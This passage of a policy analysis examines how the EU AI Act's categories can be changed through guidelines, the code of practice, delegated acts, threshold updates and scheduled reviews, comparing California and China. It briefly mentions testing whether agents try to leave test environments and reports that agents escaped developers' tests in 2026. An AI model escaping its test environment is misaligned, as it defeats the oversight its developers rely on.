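Guidelines help only where the Act's wording leaves room for interpretation. The Commission could use them to argue that a general assistant's purpose includes hiring, but not to make purpose irrelevant.

The code of practice can describe the kinds of systemic risk that model providers should look for and how to manage them. A revised code could therefore include a commitment for signatories to test whether agents try to leave a test environment. It could not place a new duty on a company that sells an office agent built on someone else's model, because the code covers only model providers' duties. It also could not change which models are in the systemic-risk tier.

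The Act sets no date for revising the code, but it requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" revisions as appropriate. The first version was due by 2 May 2025 and came out that July. The standards for high-risk systems took longer. According to the dates in the European Parliament briefing, the first was published three years and five months after the Commission requested them.

This difference in speed will matter more if the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models. The Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard is published. The standard would then replace the code, which took months to write, and could itself take years to revise.

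### What delegated acts can change

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts. Legislators may let the Commission supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law, but they must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power and decide the essential elements themselves.

The Court of Justice explained the difference in a 2012 case about sea patrols. The Council had used a procedure meant for details to adopt rules that let border guards stop ships, search them and detain people on board. The Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. The case concerned an older procedure, but the same reasoning applies to delegated acts. A new category for agents, with its own duties and its own rules on who must fulfil them, would very probably involve such choices too.

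Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses in Annex III if two conditions hold:

1. The systems are intended for use in one of the eight existing areas.
2. They pose a risk at least as great as that of the systems already on the list.

Annex III does not clearly cover software that screens prospective tenants, but one of its eight areas is access to essential private and public services. If housing counts as such a service, the Commission could add tenant screening after showing that its risk is comparable to that of credit scoring, for example. An AI companion for lonely people is harder to place, since none of the areas concerns friendship or emotional support. Regulating it as high-risk would probably require a new area, and therefore a new law, unless it recognises emotions from people's faces or voices, which is already a listed use.

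Legislators reserved for themselves the power to add areas, though the treaty does not obviously require this. They might have been able to let the Commission add areas under strict criteria.

When the Commission assesses a risk, it must consider, among other things, how independently a system acts and whether a person can override it. It can therefore cite an agent's autonomy as a reason to add a use, but it cannot create a category defined by autonomy.

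Article 7 also relies on intended purpose. Any new entry must concern systems "intended to be used" in a listed area, so the Commission probably could not add one that covers all agents that rank workers, regardless of what their providers intended. It could keep adding uses without fixing the main problem with general systems.

The Commission can also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Under similar safeguards, it can change the conditions that exempt some listed systems, such as those doing narrow procedural tasks. It must delete a condition if there is good evidence that the condition weakens protection.

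### The threshold and the Scientific Panel

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the systemic-risk threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It gives more efficient algorithms and better hardware as examples of relevant developments.

The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it has more freedom here than with Annex III. Since the amount of computation only creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, a delegated act could probably add a test of hacking ability, or even a measure of perplexity, without changing the basis of the category.

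The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission may then place that model in the tier even if it falls below the threshold. It can also appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf.

This would help with a small general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking. But the panel cannot designate the model or move the threshold itself, and its alerts cannot make an office agent high-risk. The Commission would also have to repeat the process for each such model, which could become impractical if there were hundreds.

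### How long the powers last

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the national governments. The Parliament and the Council can then block the act but not rewrite it. They have three months to object, which either can extend to six, and the act normally cannot take effect until that period ends.

Most of these powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. They then renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end, so they do not lapse if legislators fail to act. Either institution can also revoke them at any time.

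The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties without moving the start of this five-year period. The Commission will therefore have 20 months of experience with the hiring rules before the powers first come up for renewal, instead of the three years it would have had under the original dates. Its report on the powers is due nine months before the period ends, when it will have only 11 months of experience.

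### The review calendar

The European Commission's *Article 112* page contains the schedule for reviewing the Act. Together with the report on delegated powers, the main dates are:

| Deadline | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year while the delegated powers last | The uses in Annex III and the list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to extend the areas in Annex III or add new ones |
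| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| About 1 November 2028 | The delegated powers |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |
| 2 August 2031 | How well enforcement has worked |

The Commission will review the listed areas eight months after the hiring duties begin, so it will have little evidence about how the list works in practice. No review specifically covers the definition of intended purpose, although the 2029 review could include it.

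The Commission must report at set dates, but it has to propose amendments only where it considers them necessary. Scheduled reviews like this have often changed little in other fields.

### What the first yearly review found

The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (20 May 2026), proposed no change to Annex III.

The Commission had asked national governments for their views, run a public consultation and examined a database of AI incidents. Many governments thought it too early to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines on them were not ready. The consultation drew 547 responses, and about 20% of respondents suggested additions to the list.

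The report describes a "substantial number" of respondents as satisfied with the list, but that number includes people who left the question blank. Someone who answered only a question about medical devices would have been counted as satisfied with the entry on hiring. The 20% figure is more informative, because those respondents actually asked for something.

The database contained 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at around 30%. About a third of those, roughly 380, probably belonged to one of Annex III's eight areas, but a considerable number of them did not clearly match any listed use. Many involved political disinformation, often with fake videos.

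The Commission chose to monitor several possible gaps:

- **Essential services:** tenant screening, and insurance other than life and health insurance.
- **Debt collection:** systems that energy, telecom and financial companies use to pursue unpaid bills.
- **Infrastructure:** systems that keep networks running but are not safety components.
- **Companions and therapy chatbots:** products that offer emotional support without being medical devices.

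The Commission accepted that most therapy chatbots outside medical device law do not fit any use now on the list. Other rules cover some of the risk, including the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and its requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine. The Commission wanted to see first how well these rules worked.

That caution is defensible, since nobody can measure the effect of rules that do not yet apply. But the report was already out of date when it was published. Its incident data ended almost a year earlier, and it does not discuss agents or general assistants. It described the guidelines on high-risk systems as still in preparation, one day after the Commission published a draft. The next yearly assessment was due in 2026.

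The report did identify one gap that legislators closed, the lack of a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus's preamble mentions the duty to keep the banned practices under review just before it explains the new ban. The report probably did not cause the ban, because the Parliament approved the final text only 27 days later, after months of negotiation. Closing the gap took legislation because the Commission cannot change the list of banned practices by delegated act.

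Some work on agents may be starting in the Act's Advisory Forum. Uuk reports that members discussed agents and AI companions in November 2026 as possible subjects for future advice, though the Forum cannot amend anything itself.

### The unused power over the threshold

The computation threshold is a better test of the delegated powers than Annex III, because the Commission had less reason to wait. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and by then many people considered the threshold outdated.

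In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans to change the threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to make the change through a delegated act rather than through its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

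The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. At the end of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. In the Act's first two years, the Commission had used neither its power to change the threshold nor its power to change the uses in Annex III.

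The delay does not look like lock-in, because France and Germany wanted change and the procedure was available. One plausible reason for the delay is that a new threshold would not settle how to count computation or check what developers declare. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, research for the Commission's science service, finds unsettled questions about both, though it supports regular updates. A higher threshold would also release some models from testing and incident reporting, which would have been awkward in a year when agents escaped from their developers' tests.

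A sudden change could disrupt training runs that developers have already planned, but the Commission could avoid this by announcing the new number well before it takes effect.

### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

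The department must consider new evidence, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it. Only the legislature can then change the definitions.

The California review covers the categories themselves, while the EU's yearly review leaves out both the systemic-risk threshold and the Act's definitions. But the Commission can change its threshold without a new law, whereas the Californian department has no power to make changes. Combining the two approaches would be stronger than either alone. The Commission would receive a yearly public recommendation on the threshold and have to adopt it or give reasons for rejecting it.

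California's legislature can act fairly quickly if it agrees with the department. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature in 2025. But if the legislature changed the law's threshold, California would no longer match the other states that use it, unless they made the same change.

### China's successive rules

China has mostly regulated AI through separate measures for particular technologies and services. On 25 November 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covered software that generates or alters text, sound, images and video. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days later, and new Chinese rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023.

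Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats China's "deep synthesis" rules as a case of rapid obsolescence. The rules were inadequate once millions of people were using generative AI, and few people outside Chinese regulation ever used the term.

China had rules for the new products in force less than nine months after it published the old rules, whereas the EU took two and a half years to go from the Council's first text on general-purpose systems to a signed law. The Chinese regulator could act without a legislative vote, but in the EU the treaty would prevent the Commission from creating a whole new set of duties this way.

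China's 2023 measures added to the earlier rules rather than replacing them. They require providers to label generated images and video under the deep synthesis rules, so the supposedly obsolete category still has legal effects. China's method makes it easy to add categories without making it any easier to remove old ones. This layering means a company may have to check one product against several overlapping measures.

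### Four possible changes

An estimate of how long it would take to change the AI Act has to include the time the Commission needs to gather evidence. The first yearly review took about 12 months from the first consultations to the report. The objection period for a delegated act would add three to six months.

The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, but it had an urgent deadline and mostly adjusted existing rules. The original Act took about three years and two months. Legislation to add a single new area would probably take somewhere between the two. Adding a category for agents would take closer to as long as the original Act, because legislators would have to define an agent, decide when duties start, and divide those duties among the model's developer, the agent's seller and the customer.

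| Change | Legal route | Who decides | Likely time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a use, such as tenant screening | Delegated act under Article 7, if the use fits an existing area | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 15 to 18 months from the first consultations, plus drafting | The length of the first review and the period for objections |
| Add an area, such as emotional support | Legislation | The Parliament and the Council, after a Commission proposal | 1 to 2 years from the proposal | Longer than the Omnibus, shorter than the original Act |
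| Move the 10^25 threshold | Delegated act under Article 51(3) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 6 to 12 months once the Commission decides to act | The period for objections, plus a rough allowance for drafting and consulting experts |
| Create a category for agents | Legislation | The Parliament and the Council, after a Commission proposal | 2 to 3 years from the proposal, then time for companies to prepare | The original Act, and the two and a half years that the rules for general-purpose models took |
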